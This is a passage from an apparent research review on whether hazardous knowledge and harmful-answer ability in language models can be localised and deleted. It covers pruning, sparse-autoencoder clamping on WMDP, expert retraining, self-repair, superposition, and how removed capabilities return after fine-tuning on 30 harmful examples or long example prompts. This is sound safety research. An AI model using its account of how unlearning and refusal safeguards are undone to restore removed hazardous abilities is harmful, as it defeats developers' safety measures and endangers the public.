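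TriviaQA also covers almost every subject, so the control doesn't show whether a narrow body of knowledge can be removed. Some very narrow knowledge seems to be reachable through a single neuron. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) looked for neurons tied to particular named entities, such as Barack Obama, and multiplied each neuron's output by a negative number. For 131 of 200 neurons, the model recalled substantially less about the entity and remained stable. The paper interprets such a neuron as part of how the model accesses many facts about the entity, so the facts may be stored elsewhere.

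Knowledge of virology is much broader than knowledge of one person and much narrower than trivia, so neither experiment predicts how cleanly a developer could remove it. The trivia result is the more worrying of the two because virology shares a great deal with ordinary biology. A developer might face the same trade-off, weakening the model's knowledge of useful biology along with the hazardous kind.

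The small set of weights behind harmful answers may also matter less for technical hazards because those weights are closely tied to topics the model has been trained to refuse. Many of the questions in a weapons project are ordinary scientific questions, which models answer for students every day. Pruning may leave those answers unaffected, and a person with enough expertise could assemble them without making a request that the model would treat as harmful.

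The pruned models' answers to harmless financial questions give some idea of what the models retain on subjects close to a refused topic. The two Qwen models refused only 1.4 and 0.5 percent of these questions and answered about nine in ten at length, often after an apology. Their financial knowledge therefore seems largely intact, although Orgad and colleagues noticed a mild loss of coherence. Llama refused most of the questions, so its answers don't show whether it lost any knowledge, but a multiple-choice test on finance could.

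### Suppressing WMDP answers with sparse autoencoder features

Some researchers have used sparse autoencoders to try to remove hazardous knowledge directly. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the residual stream at one layer as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Many features respond to a recognisable subject. Many of the model's components, such as neurons and heads, can write to the same feature, so a number of features can't be converted into a number of components.

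In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) studied two small Google Gemma models. The older one, gemma-2b-it, answered 44 percent of the 1,273 WMDP biology questions correctly. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only the 172 questions that it answered correctly in all 24 possible orders of the four options.

The first experiment used one feature, which responds to text about evolution, mutation and natural selection, and one question, about antibiotic resistance in bats. Setting the feature to zero left the probability of the right answer above 0.99. The answer changed only when the feature was set to a negative value whenever it was active. At about −20, the model gave a wrong option a probability above 0.99. That is far outside the feature's normal range, since its highest natural value on WMDP text was about 11.

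Zeroing a feature tests whether the model depends on it, and here the model did not. The negative value added a strong signal that the model would never normally produce. The model's response also doesn't look like forgetting. A model that had lost the fact should have spread its probability over the options and been right in about six of the 24 orders by chance. This model put high probability on a particular wrong answer and got 19 of the 24 orders wrong.

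In the newer model, gemma-2-2b-it, Farrell and colleagues forced 10, 20 or 50 features to negative values at once. Using 10 gave the best trade-off between suppressing WMDP answers and preserving predictions on ordinary web text. They compared this method with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), the retraining method that Li and colleagues had proposed for removing hazardous knowledge. Changing the features could suppress WMDP answers about as well as RMU and disturbed predictions on web text less, but it did more damage to the model's performance on MMLU questions. Farrell and colleagues chose MMLU subjects unrelated to biology (history, geography, computer science and human ageing), so the comparison doesn't measure the most important side effect, the loss of ordinary biology knowledge.

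As a control, Farrell and colleagues pushed the residual stream along the direction of a randomly chosen feature whenever a biology feature became active. This suppressed WMDP answers much less well than the original push in gemma-2-2b-it, but just as effectively in gemma-2b-it. The second result suggests that the biology features in gemma-2b-it only served to detect the subject, and that any large disturbance would then spoil the answer.

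In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) reduced the side effects by activating the intervention less often. They used a dictionary of about 16,000 features at one layer of gemma-2-2b, a version without instruction training.

| Intervention | WMDP biology | MMLU subset |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% |
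| Five biology features forced negative | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| Ten biology features as triggers, one refusal feature forced negative | 27.2% | 53.5% |

With five features, the model kept only 14 percent of its advantage over guessing on WMDP, but 93 percent of its advantage on the MMLU questions. In the version in the last row, the biology features only decided when to intervene, and the intervention changed a single feature whose label links it to refusal. WMDP accuracy fell even further. A refusal feature is unlikely to store facts about viruses, so the intervention must have disrupted the model's use of its knowledge. The five-feature result therefore doesn't show that the model's knowledge of hazardous biology depends on those features. Farrell and colleagues acknowledge that their own method leaves the original knowledge in the weights.

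### The missing count for hazardous knowledge

A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that removes neurons, layers or experts from a model and reports how many of them its WMDP knowledge depends on. The closest result, in *SEUF* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), comes from retraining rather than removal. The paper studied mixture-of-experts models, which split each feed-forward block into many smaller blocks called experts and use a router to send each token to a few of them. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, where the router chooses from 64 experts in each layer, about six to nine experts per layer handled most of the tokens in WMDP-related text.

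Zhuang and colleagues picked the single most active expert in the whole model and retrained it to forget, leaving nearly everything else fixed. This changed 0.06 percent of the weights, or about 9 million in models of roughly 15 billion. As a control, they retrained a randomly chosen expert. The table shows the results with RMU as the retraining method.

| | Qwen1.5-MoE, WMDP | Qwen1.5-MoE, utility | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, WMDP | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, utility |
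|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41.9% | 59.8% | 38.0% | 55.5% |
| Most active expert retrained | 25.4% | 53.5% | 28.6% | 54.2% |
| Random expert retrained | 35.1% | 59.5% | 27.2% | 51.8% |

In the Qwen model, retraining the most active expert reduced WMDP accuracy to chance, while retraining a random expert had a much smaller effect. In DeepSeek, retraining a random expert lowered the WMDP score slightly more than retraining the chosen one, but also reduced utility more. Retraining can evidently make an expert disrupt biology answers even if it stores no biology knowledge. The 0.06 percent figure therefore measures how few weights are enough to disrupt the answers, and the DeepSeek result gives no reason to think those weights stored the knowledge.

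Zeroing the most active expert, and then a random one, would be a better test of where the knowledge is. Even then, an expert may be active on WMDP text for reasons unrelated to biology, such as the language or the question format. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) tries to exclude such experts before locating knowledge. It ignores the first and last few layers, subtracts each expert's average activity for the language in use, and rules out any expert that ranks in the top 1 percent on more than 5 percent of a dataset. That removes about 5 percent of all experts, and different cutoffs would leave a different set to count.

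A WMDP count would also face a problem seen in experiments on other kinds of knowledge. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) suppresses knowledge by partly closing "gates" on selected neurons. On a test of forgetting facts about real people, restricting the method to a fifth as many neurons made both forgetting and utility worse, because the remaining gates were closed harder to compensate. When the strength of an intervention can vary, a stronger push on fewer neurons can replace a weaker push on more, so the number of neurons alone is weak evidence of how many the knowledge depends on.

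*Mechanistic Interpretability of LoRA-Adapted Language Models for Nuclear Reactor Safety Applications* (2025) comes closer to the technical knowledge at issue by studying a model fine-tuned on reactor safety. Silencing six specialised neurons together had a significant effect, but silencing most of them individually did not. The paper concludes that the knowledge is distributed over a circuit. The result shows that the six neurons matter to the answers as a group, but not that reactor knowledge depends on only six neurons. Similar doubts apply to older work on "knowledge neurons". *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) notes that later research questioned whether the interventions in that work located the knowledge or acted through more diffuse mechanisms.

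### From benchmark questions to a hazardous task

Even a reliable count for WMDP would cover only the weights needed to answer multiple-choice questions, and a weapons project takes much more than that. Li and colleagues describe the biological route as starting with an idea, then repeating a loop of designing, building, testing and learning from the results until the agent is ready for release. A cyberattack involves reconnaissance, finding a weakness and writing code to exploit it, the attack itself, and whatever follows. The benchmark has questions for most of these stages, but a person working through them also has to plan, notice when something has gone wrong, work out why, and change the procedure.

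A model uses the same abilities to help a student with a failed experiment or a programmer with a bug. The smallest set of components sufficient for the hazardous task would include those that support these abilities, along with those for general biology or programming and for language. That set is probably a large part of the model. Developers could not delete it without making the model useless, and a count of only the components that store hazardous facts would leave most of it out.

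This is one form of the dual-use objection, that the components behind a dangerous capability mostly serve legitimate purposes too. The objection also applies to the facts. Li and colleagues warn that removing scientific knowledge, especially in cybersecurity, may harm defenders as much as attackers. Their questions on viral vectors, for example, concern research with important uses in gene therapy. They tried to limit the damage by writing questions mainly about offensive knowledge, and they suggest giving approved researchers the original model and everyone else the altered one.

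Removing part of a capability may be enough, because a task with several necessary steps fails if any one of them fails. Li and colleagues argue that removing knowledge of a cyberweapon's components reduces the hazard, since the weapon needs a payload, a trigger and a means of infection. In a hypothetical project with five independent stages, a user who has an 80 percent chance of completing each stage with the model's help has a 33 percent chance (0.8⁵) of completing all five. If removing some knowledge lowers the chance for one stage to 10 percent, the overall chance falls to 4 percent.

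The reply is a sound argument for removing knowledge if the missing part is indispensable and hard to replace. In the example, if the user can find the missing information elsewhere and raise that stage back to 60 percent, the overall chance recovers to 25 percent. This is a real concern for the knowledge that WMDP covers, because Li and colleagues say that a low-skilled person could find much of what the benchmark asks about building biological agents through routine online searches. A model that has lost those facts but kept its general skills could also find sources with a search tool or help a user understand them. The hardest parts to replace may be skills that a benchmark of facts doesn't measure. Li and colleagues say that finding a weakness in a valuable target and writing the code to exploit it is often the hardest stage of a cyberattack, and can take years.

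Deleting a few thousand weights might block a weapons project by removing one indispensable fact. Those weights would then be a destroying set for the task, but the model would still have the planning, troubleshooting and science that make up the rest of the capability. The count would therefore apply to the task, not to the whole capability. A trial with a safe stand-in task could show whether the block holds in practice, if the participants also had ordinary search tools.

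## Capabilities spread across many components

The capability to perform a hazardous task that requires planning, scientific knowledge and fluent language must draw on many of a model's components. Researchers often call such a capability "distributed", but the term can describe four different arrangements, each of which distorts a component count differently.

| Arrangement | Effect of removing one component | How a count goes wrong |
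|---|---|---|
| Scatter: a small number of weights in many layers | Usually small | About right in weights, too high in neurons, heads or layers |
| Copies: several components that do the same job at the same time | Little or none | Too low if the experiment removes one component at a time |
| Takeover: a component that starts doing a job when another fails | Little or none | Too low one at a time, too high if the total includes backups that the intact model doesn't use |
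| Sharing: components that serve several capabilities | Damage to several capabilities | Too high as a measure of what one capability uses alone, too low if the experiment spares shared components |

One capability can combine all four.

### Few weights in many layers

The weights that B-TAP pruned make up a tiny share of each model, but they could still sit close together. Orgad and colleagues tested this by pruning only those weights that fell within a limited range of consecutive layers. A range succeeded if the model's harm score after this pruning came within 0.05 of its score after pruning the whole set. They decided in advance to call a mechanism localised only if a range of at most a quarter of the layers succeeded.

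The search first tested each half of the model. If one half succeeded, the search kept splitting it, then trimmed the result one layer at a time. If neither half succeeded, the search tried every range of layers half the model's length, and tried quarter-length ranges only inside a half-length range that worked.

A comparison search on weights linked to refusal found the whole effect in 5 consecutive layers out of 32 in Llama, 6 out of 48 in the 14-billion-weight Qwen model, and 7 out of 64 in the 32-billion-weight one. The results were different for the weights behind harmful answers. The table gives harm scores on the HEx-PHI requests in the strongest condition.

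| Chosen weights pruned in | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.46 |
| First half only | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Second half only | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Best half-length range | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.62 |

In Llama, pruning one half-length range of layers (2 to 17, counting from 0) worked as well as pruning the whole set. Pruning any of the quarter-length ranges tested inside it left the score at 0.61 or higher, compared with 0.67 for the unpruned model. In the Qwen models, no half-length range worked, so the search ended before reaching quarter-length ranges. A quarter-length range could still work there, but only if pruning more layers around it brought harmful answers back.

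Orgad and colleagues conclude that the result counts against the idea that pruning cuts one step on a pathway, because the search should have found a single step in a few neighbouring layers. That seems right for a step that exists in one place. Their scores also suggest that weights in different layers can partly stand in for each other. If the two halves of a model had independent effects, the reductions would add up, and the unpruned score would have to be

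first half only + second half only − all layers

For the 14-billion-weight model, this gives 0.70 + 0.63 − 0.13 = 1.20, which is impossible on a scale that ends at 1. Pruning either half alone leaves most of the harmful ability, but pruning both removes most of it. Llama shows a smaller version of this effect. Disabling either layers 2 to 9 or layers 10 to 17 alone should lower the score by no more than 0.06, but disabling both groups lowers it by 0.35.

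This pattern could arise because the two halves do the same job, or because the capability tolerates damage up to some level and then fails. Pruning a random half of the chosen weights, taken from all layers, would help distinguish between these explanations. If the model still gave harmful answers after that, the amount of damage would matter more than its location.

The Llama result also means that the published set is probably larger than necessary. If the chosen weights are spread evenly over the layers, about half of them lie outside layers 2 to 17, and a researcher could restore those without losing the effect. Layers 2 to 17 were the best of 17 ranges, so their score owes something to luck, but it is close enough to the full set's score that the conclusion still holds.

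How widely the weights are scattered matters most when someone converts a count from one unit to another. Removing every neuron that contains one of Llama's 80,000 pruned weights could delete up to 80,000 neurons, or 17 percent of the total, and removing every affected layer could delete the whole model. The refusal weights came from the older method, which selected roughly 200 million weights in Llama, so five layers probably hold about 30 million of them. Refusal is concentrated in fewer layers than harmful-response generation but involves several hundred times as many weights. Part of that gap in weights comes from the different selection methods, and a layer search on B-TAP's much smaller refusal set would make a fairer comparison.

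### Several copies of one function

Copying a repeated sequence is one of the simplest things a language model does, and researchers understand it well. Copying requires two kinds of attention head working in series. A previous-token head records the token before each position. When the current token has appeared earlier in the text, an induction head finds the position whose record matches it and raises the probability that the token at that position comes next.

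Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, removed one attention head at a time from models of four sizes, at two points in training, and checked whether they could still copy. Soon after the smallest model learned to copy, two heads were individually necessary, each of a different kind. A model with 160 million weights also had two. Fully trained models with 410 million and 1 billion weights had none. Accuracy stayed at 0.95, the same as in the intact model, whichever head was removed.

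Taken literally, those counts mean that copying depends on two heads in a small model and none in a large one. Dong then looked for the smallest group of heads that stopped the copying when removed together. This took one or two heads in the small or early models and three in the large, fully trained ones.

Three still doesn't measure how many heads copying uses. In the earlier example with steps and copies, the smallest set whose removal destroyed the ability had one component for each copy of the least duplicated step, however many components the other steps used. If large models work the same way, the result means that some step has about three copies. Dong similarly notes that the size of the set measures how hard the ability is to destroy, not how many parts it has.

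The paper recommends analyzing a model shortly after an ability appears, before copies of the components involved form. This is possible with Pythia and OLMo, whose developers published versions from throughout training. Most open models are available only in their final version, when removing single heads is least informative. It is also not known when a model acquires a hazardous capability, and it may not acquire it all at once.

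Removing single heads seems to work well before copies form. Dong examined seven abilities, including subject-verb agreement and counting, in three Pythia models at five fairly early points in training. In 32 combinations of ability, model and training point, the model had the ability and at least two heads were individually necessary. Removing one of those heads left a median of 16.7 percent of the ability, while removing a random other head left 100 percent. If K heads contributed equally, removing one would leave 1 − 1/K of the ability, or 50 percent for two heads and 83 percent for six. All 32 results fell below the figure for equal shares, which suggests that the heads form a chain that needs every head to work.

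The heavy damage partly reflects how the test chose its cases, because a head counted as necessary only if removing it alone did heavy damage. This criterion also excluded any combinations in which copies of a head masked the effect of removing it. The result is therefore better evidence that chains exist than that they are typical.

An ability that depends on a chain of components is easy to break. When Dong added random noise to the weights of Pythia models, the previous-token head tolerated 5.3 to 6.4 times as much noise as the induction head, which relies on it. The number of components involved doesn't by itself indicate how hard an ability is to remove, because additional steps in series make it more fragile and additional copies make it more robust. These results come from a single preprint about simple abilities in models with at most 1.4 billion weights, and no comparable measurement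 exists for anything as complex as planning an experiment.

### Components that take over

A model can have several components that do the same job while it is intact. It can also have components that do little until another one fails, then compensate for it. Researchers call this compensation self-repair, or the Hydra effect. It happens within the same run of the model, with no further training.

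For example, GPT-2 small's circuit for choosing the right name has eight backup heads that are easy to miss because their contribution becomes important only when the main heads stop working.

Takeover can be measured because every component adds its output to the residual stream. A researcher can calculate how much a head's own output contributes to the score of the right answer while everything else stays fixed. Call this direct contribution d. The researcher then removes the head, lets the later layers respond, and records the actual fall in the score, Δ. The fraction that the rest of the model compensates for is

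1 − Δ/d

Suppose an attention head contributes 2.0 to the answer's score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.6 because the rest of the model makes up 70 percent of the loss. A researcher who counts only components whose removal lowers the score by at least 1.0 would leave this head out, even though it supplied most of the score in the intact model.

The fraction can understate compensation because a head can also affect the answer indirectly, through later components that use its output. If removing the head deprives them of something they need, Δ grows and hides part of the compensation. The fraction can also overstate compensation. GPT-2 has heads that lower the score of the right answer, and if such a head has less to counteract after a removal, the score recovers even though no component has replaced the removed head's contribution.

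If removing one component has no effect, the model may have other active copies of it, or dormant backups that take over when it fails. Dong describes the heads in the larger models as interchangeable copies, but the removal results would fit dormant backups equally well. Measuring each head's direct contribution in the intact model would distinguish the two, because backups contribute little until another component fails.

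Whether to count backup components depends on the purpose of the measurement. Pochinkov and Schoots recomputed their scores after every round of pruning, which lets a search find backups once they become active. The resulting total includes components that the intact model hardly used. It therefore overstates how many components the model normally uses for a task, but it is the right count for a developer who wants to delete the ability, since the backups must be removed too.

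### Components with several functions

If every component served only one ability, a developer could delete the components behind unwanted abilities and keep the rest. Michaud and colleagues discuss two reasons why networks don't develop this way. First, ordinary training doesn't reward keeping a function within particular neurons. Second, according to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons, so features must share neurons.

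A network with two neurons and three features shows what superposition does to a count. Each feature is a pair of activations:

- F₁ = (1, 0)
- F₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)
- F₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, the network multiplies the current activations by that feature's pair and adds the results. When F₂ is present, its reading is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The reading for F₁ is then −0.5 instead of 0, but this interference does little harm if features rarely occur together.

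Zeroing the second neuron leaves F₁ intact but turns both F₂ and F₃ into (−0.5, 0), which makes them indistinguishable. Zeroing the first neuron erases F₁ and weakens the readings of the other two from 1 to 0.75. By this test, F₁ depends on one neuron and F₂ and F₃ depend on two each, a total of five in a network with only two. Counts for separate capabilities therefore can't be added together, and the count for one capability doesn't show how much of the model removing it would free for other uses.

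Michaud and colleagues studied sharing in small networks trained on parity tasks, which require determining whether certain positions in a string of bits contain an odd number of ones. Each string had 6 control bits and 18 task bits, with each control bit linked to three different task bits. When only one control bit is on, the answer is the parity of its three task bits. When three control bits are on, the answer is the parity of all nine linked bits. For example, if the three groups are 101, 111 and 001, their parities are 0, 1 and 1, and the combined answer is 0 because there are six ones. A network that can do the three simple tasks can therefore solve the composite task by combining their answers.

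The networks learned six simple tasks and two composite tasks, each combining a different three of the six. Michaud and colleagues treated one composite as the wanted skill and the other as the unwanted one. When they pruned the neurons that mattered least to the wanted skill, performance on it soon dropped. But 1,000 steps of further training on that skill's data restored performance, even in networks that had lost many more neurons than it took to cause the drop.

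They argue that 1,000 steps (5 million examples) are too few to learn the skill from nothing, so the pruned networks must have kept part of the mechanism. A separate experiment makes this plausible. None of 40 networks trained only on a composite task learned it within 2 billion examples, but 27 did when the training also included its simple parts. However, that composite covered 16 bits out of 64, which is much harder than 9 out of 18. Training new networks on the nine-bit composite alone for 1,000 steps would be a better control.

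Michaud and colleagues then pruned as much as they could while keeping the wanted skill recoverable. A little further training could often also bring back part of the unwanted skill, which the pruning had hidden but not fully removed. In other networks, the same procedure did remove it. The outcome depended on the network's width and its random starting weights.

A count of the neurons that serve only the unwanted skill might include every neuron the skill uses in a network where the two skills happen to be separate. The count could be close to zero in another network with the same design and training data, even if it performs the skill equally well. B-TAP has a similar limitation because it spares weights that matter for harmless text. Counting every component whose removal hurts the dangerous capability would instead attribute much of the model's general language ability to that capability.

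### Heads that impede a task

A component that several tasks share can also harm one of them. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, looked for attention heads whose removal improves a model. They ran three models, each with about 3 billion weights, on four tests covering arithmetic, programming, everyday inference and reading comprehension.

For each model and test, they removed each head on its own and shortlisted the ten whose removal helped most on a set of practice examples. They then compared all 175 possible groups of one, two or three heads from that shortlist, chose the best group, and tested it on questions they hadn't used to choose it.

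Accuracy rose in all 12 combinations of model and test, by between 1.29 and 13.10 percentage points. The largest gain was in arithmetic, where SmolLM3 went from 70.4 to 83.5 percent with at most three heads removed. Some of the gains are small enough that they could be due to chance, such as the 1.6 points on the programming test, which is eight problems out of 500. But chance does not easily explain gains in all 12 combinations.

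Nguyen and colleagues offer a possible explanation in a simplified model with three heads and two tasks. Both tasks supply an input U, which is 1 or −1. In task A the model should ignore U, and in task B it should add a times U to its answer, where a is a number. The model has to use the same multiplier β for U in both tasks. Its squared error from U is β² on task A and (a − β)² on task B, and the average error is smallest when β = a/2.

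If a = 2, training settles on β = 1, with an error of 1 on each task. Nguyen and colleagues prove that training from small starting weights concentrates U in a particular head. Removing that head sets β to 0, which lowers the error on task A from 1 to 0 and raises the error on task B from 1 to 4. The head makes the model worse at task A, even though training found the best possible compromise between the two tasks.

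They do not claim that this happens in the three language models. If it does, each gain should come with a loss on some other task, which would be easy to look for with a broad set of tests.

Heads like these complicate a count in two ways. A ranking that ignores the sign of each effect will list them among the components that a capability depends on, even though removing them would improve the capability. And when an experiment removes helpful and impeding heads together, their effects partly cancel, so more components may have to be removed before the capability fails. A developer who prunes a model to make it smaller or cheaper to run could also remove heads that were suppressing a hazardous ability, so it would be sensible to repeat the hazard tests after pruning.

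### Evidence for specialised domains

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* reports that language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning each rely on largely separate neurons. The finding comes from 46 tasks across these four domains, tested in six models with 24 to 123 billion weights.

Every problem in the experiment has a near-identical twin with a different answer, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. A neuron's score is

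(activation on the problem − activation on its twin) × gradient

where the gradient is the rate at which the model's preference for the right answer changes with the neuron's activation. For each task, the experiment selected the 0.1 percent of neurons with the highest scores, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. Two tasks from the same domain had an average Jaccard index of 0.129, which means that they shared about 23 percent of these neurons. Tasks from different domains had an index of 0.030 and shared about 6 percent.

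The next experiment disabled the neurons selected for one task while the model worked on another. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when both tasks belonged to the same domain and 2.5 points when they belonged to different domains. The ratio was largest for language, where accuracy fell 44 times as much within the domain as in other domains. For social reasoning, the drops were 7.9 points within the domain and 2.0 points in other domains, and the difference was not statistically significant. Shared vocabulary within a domain doesn't seem to explain the pattern. In GPT-2, which handles the vocabulary but can't do the reasoning tasks, language was separate from the other domains, but the three kinds of reasoning were not separate from one another.

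The main experiment replaced each neuron's activation with its value on the twin problem, which pushes the model towards a wrong answer. In one model, Qwen2.5-32B, the paper compares this with mean and zero ablation. All three methods hurt the same domain most, but the average drop within a domain was 5.6 to 32.9 points with the twin's values and 1.5 to 8.5 points with mean or zero ablation. These neurons are therefore specialised but are not a destroying set, because disabling them leaves most of the ability in place. The rest of the ability must come from other neurons, or from copies and backups of these.

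### How both findings could be true

The contrast between domains fades as more neurons are selected. The overlaps in the table are averages over the six models, and the accuracy drops are for Qwen2.5-32B. The last column shows how a domain's neurons affect tasks from other domains.

| Neurons selected per task | Overlap, same domain | Overlap, different domains | Accuracy drop, same domain | Accuracy drop, different domains |
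|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 points | 1.2 points |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 points | 2.0 points |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 points | 6.2 points |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 points | 16.6 points |

The highest-ranked neurons are specialised, and those further down the ranking are increasingly shared between abilities. The top 0.1 percent for different abilities therefore look like separate modules, while the top 5 percent overlap considerably. Destroying an ability completely may require removing the top 5 percent, which will also damage other abilities.

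The scoring method also biases the results towards separation between domains. A neuron that behaves identically on 86 + 15 and 86 + 16 scores zero, even if the model needs it to process both problems. Comparing such similar problems therefore excludes most general-purpose neurons from the count before the domains are compared. This is a reasonable way to find neurons that are distinctive to arithmetic, but it can't show how many neurons arithmetic needs.

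The parity experiments and the domain experiments also differ greatly in how similar the compared skills are. Michaud and colleagues tried to separate two skills of the same kind, which differed only in the bits they used. In the domain experiments, two arithmetic tasks would count as the same domain, and tasks like that did share neurons. The findings of overlap between similar skills and separation between dissimilar ones are therefore compatible.

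A developer removing dangerous virology from a model would usually need to separate it from ordinary virology, which is harder than separating it from a distant domain such as social reasoning. Evidence that some domains use specialised neurons gives no reason to expect that dangerous and ordinary virology use different ones.

An experiment could test this directly using pairs of harmless skills that range from closely related, such as two topics within one branch of biology, to distant, such as biology and arithmetic. For each pair, researchers would rank the neurons in two ways: by comparing closely matched problems and by measuring the change in loss on whole answers. They would then remove between 0.05 and 5 percent of the neurons and measure both skills immediately and after brief retraining. Repeating the experiment on small models trained from several random starting points would show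 how much the results vary by chance.

If overlap rises steadily as skills get closer, both sets of findings are correct, and the number of components a developer could safely delete would depend mainly on the nearest useful skill. If even close skills have separate top-ranked neurons, and removing those neurons is enough to stop one skill permanently, then selective deletion is more promising than the parity network results suggest.

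## Capabilities that return after retraining

Further training can restore a capability that pruning has disabled, as it did in some of the parity networks in the previous section. The amount of training needed is another measure of what the pruning removed, and it doesn't require counting components.

### The recovered fraction

The recovered fraction, R, compares how much of a score retraining restores with how much pruning took away:

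R = (score after retraining − score after pruning) / (original score − score after pruning)

R is 0 if retraining restores nothing and 1 if it restores the original score. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, pruned half the neurons of DistilBERT, a small language model that they had trained to find the names of people, places and organisations in text. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed names and false ones, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. After two more passes through the training data, the score was 0.915. The recovered fraction is therefore

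R = (0.915 − 0.034) / (0.937 − 0.034) = 0.881 / 0.903 = 0.98

R is hard to interpret without knowing the amount of retraining data and the number of training steps. With enough of both, training can give a model capabilities it never had, so R will approach 1 for almost any pruned model that can still learn. An R of 0.98 after ten steps would suggest that the pruned model still had most of what the capability needs, but the same R after a million steps would be very weak evidence of that.

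Studies need to report the number of training steps as well as epochs, or passes through the training data, because an epoch takes more steps on a larger dataset. With ten examples per step, one epoch takes 100 steps on 1,000 examples and 1,000 steps on 10,000. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found this problem in BLUR, an earlier benchmark, which had reported that removed knowledge returns more strongly when the retraining text is closer to the topic of that knowledge. Larger sets of text got more training steps, so the effect of topic was hard to separate from the effect of more training. Recovery also didn't rise steadily during training, so a single measurement at the end could mislead.

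R also depends on how far the score fell before retraining. Suppose two methods are applied to the same model, which scores 65 percent on WMDP. The first lowers the score to 25 percent and the second to 45 percent, and retraining then raises both to 55 percent. R is 30/40 = 0.75 for the first method and 10/20 = 0.5 for the second, so the second looks more durable even though both models end up with the same score. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) deals with this by comparing models with nearly the same score before retraining, and by reporting the score after retraining as well as the change.

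A score can also recover for reasons that have little to do with the capability. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), one removal method left the model Zephyr-7B with only 26 percent accuracy on general questions. Retraining raised this to 55 percent, and accuracy on the targeted knowledge rose by 17 points. The paper concludes that retraining had partly repaired a collapsed model rather than restored the targeted knowledge. Three badly damaged versions of Llama-3.1-8B stayed collapsed and regained at most 1.2 points. Without a measure of general performance, their low recovery would look like durable removal.

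### Concepts that moved to other neurons

Lo and colleagues studied which part of a model represents a concept after the model relearns it. They ranked neurons by how differently they respond to place names and to other words, pruned the top half, and retrained the model on the same task as before. They did this with DistilBERT and two versions of GPT-2. As a control, they also pruned random neurons from one of the GPT-2 versions, DistilGPT2. The table gives F1 scores for all kinds of name, averaged over three runs.

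| | DistilBERT, place-name neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, place-name neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, random neurons pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| After 2 epochs | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| After 8 epochs | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |
| R after 2 epochs | 0.98 | 1.41 | 0.50 |
| R after 8 epochs | 0.99 | 2.49 | 1.04 |

DistilGPT2's original score was low, and the extra training evidently raised it above that level, so its R of 2.49 includes new improvement as well as recovery of what was lost. Giving the unpruned model the same extra training, and using its new score as the original score in the formula, would correct for this.

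Unexpectedly, pruning random neurons as a control damaged DistilGPT2 far more than pruning the neurons that respond to place names, so the ranking did not find the neurons that the task depends on most. Lo and colleagues note that the randomly pruned model recovered more slowly. That is true when recovery is measured by R, but this model also had more to recover, and it gained more in the first two epochs (0.111 versus 0.069).

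After retraining, the neurons that responded most to place names were in different layers. In DistilBERT, the last layer's share of these neurons fell from 22 to 9 percent, and the share two layers earlier rose from 14 to 20 percent. DistilGPT2 showed a similar shift towards earlier layers, but in the larger GPT-2 model the neurons were spread about evenly across layers. Many of the neurons that came to respond to place names had previously responded to something similar. One DistilBERT neuron that had responded to "Egyptian" and "Bronze" also responded to "Damascus" and "Maltese" after retraining. Lo and colleagues suggest that such neurons were primed to relearn the concept, but they caution against drawing a firm link.

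These measurements identify the neurons that respond most to place names, but they don't show that the retrained model relies on them. The ranking is relative, so some neurons would rank highest even in a model that had lost the concept entirely. A direct test would be to prune the newly responsive neurons and check whether the F1 score falls again. If it did, the original count would have missed the neurons that the retrained model uses for the concept. A second round of pruning might also reduce utility more than the first, because these neurons seem to serve their old function as well as the new one.

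The speed of recovery is weaker evidence that the concept survived pruning than it seems. The training set has 14,987 sentences and each step used eight, so two epochs took about 3,700 steps. DistilBERT originally learned the task in three epochs, and the pruned model still scored slightly below the original after eight epochs of retraining. The pruned model therefore recovered no faster than an intact model learns the task, as we would expect if retraining had mostly taught the task again.

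### Thirty harmful examples

Orgad and colleagues retrained their pruned models on far less data: 30 harmful requests with answers, which they had checked by hand. They also tuned the training to make the recovery as strong as possible, which is good practice because a weak attempt would make the pruning look more durable than it is.

After retraining, the pruned models largely regained the ability to generate harmful responses, at least by the StrongREJECT score. But when Orgad and colleagues read the answers, they found that many had the form of a harmful answer without the content. They had another language model rate, from 1 to 10, how useful each answer would be to someone with bad intentions. The median rating was 9 for all three unpruned models after the same training. The pruned models' ratings were lower, with more answers between 1 and 4. For example, when asked for a tool that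 writes fake business reviews, the unpruned Llama model gave a full technical specification and scored 0.95 on StrongREJECT. The pruned model gave the tool a name and a one-sentence description, and still scored 0.81.

R would therefore be higher if calculated from StrongREJECT scores than from the usefulness ratings. StrongREJECT measures how specific and convincing an answer seems, and a model can learn to imitate those qualities from a few examples. Even the usefulness ratings, which are stricter, come from a language model, not from an expert who checked whether the instructions would work.

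Long prompts of examples also restored much of the behaviour in the pruned Llama model without any change to the weights, though not in the Qwen models. The weights left in Llama after pruning must have been enough to produce those answers with the help of such a prompt.

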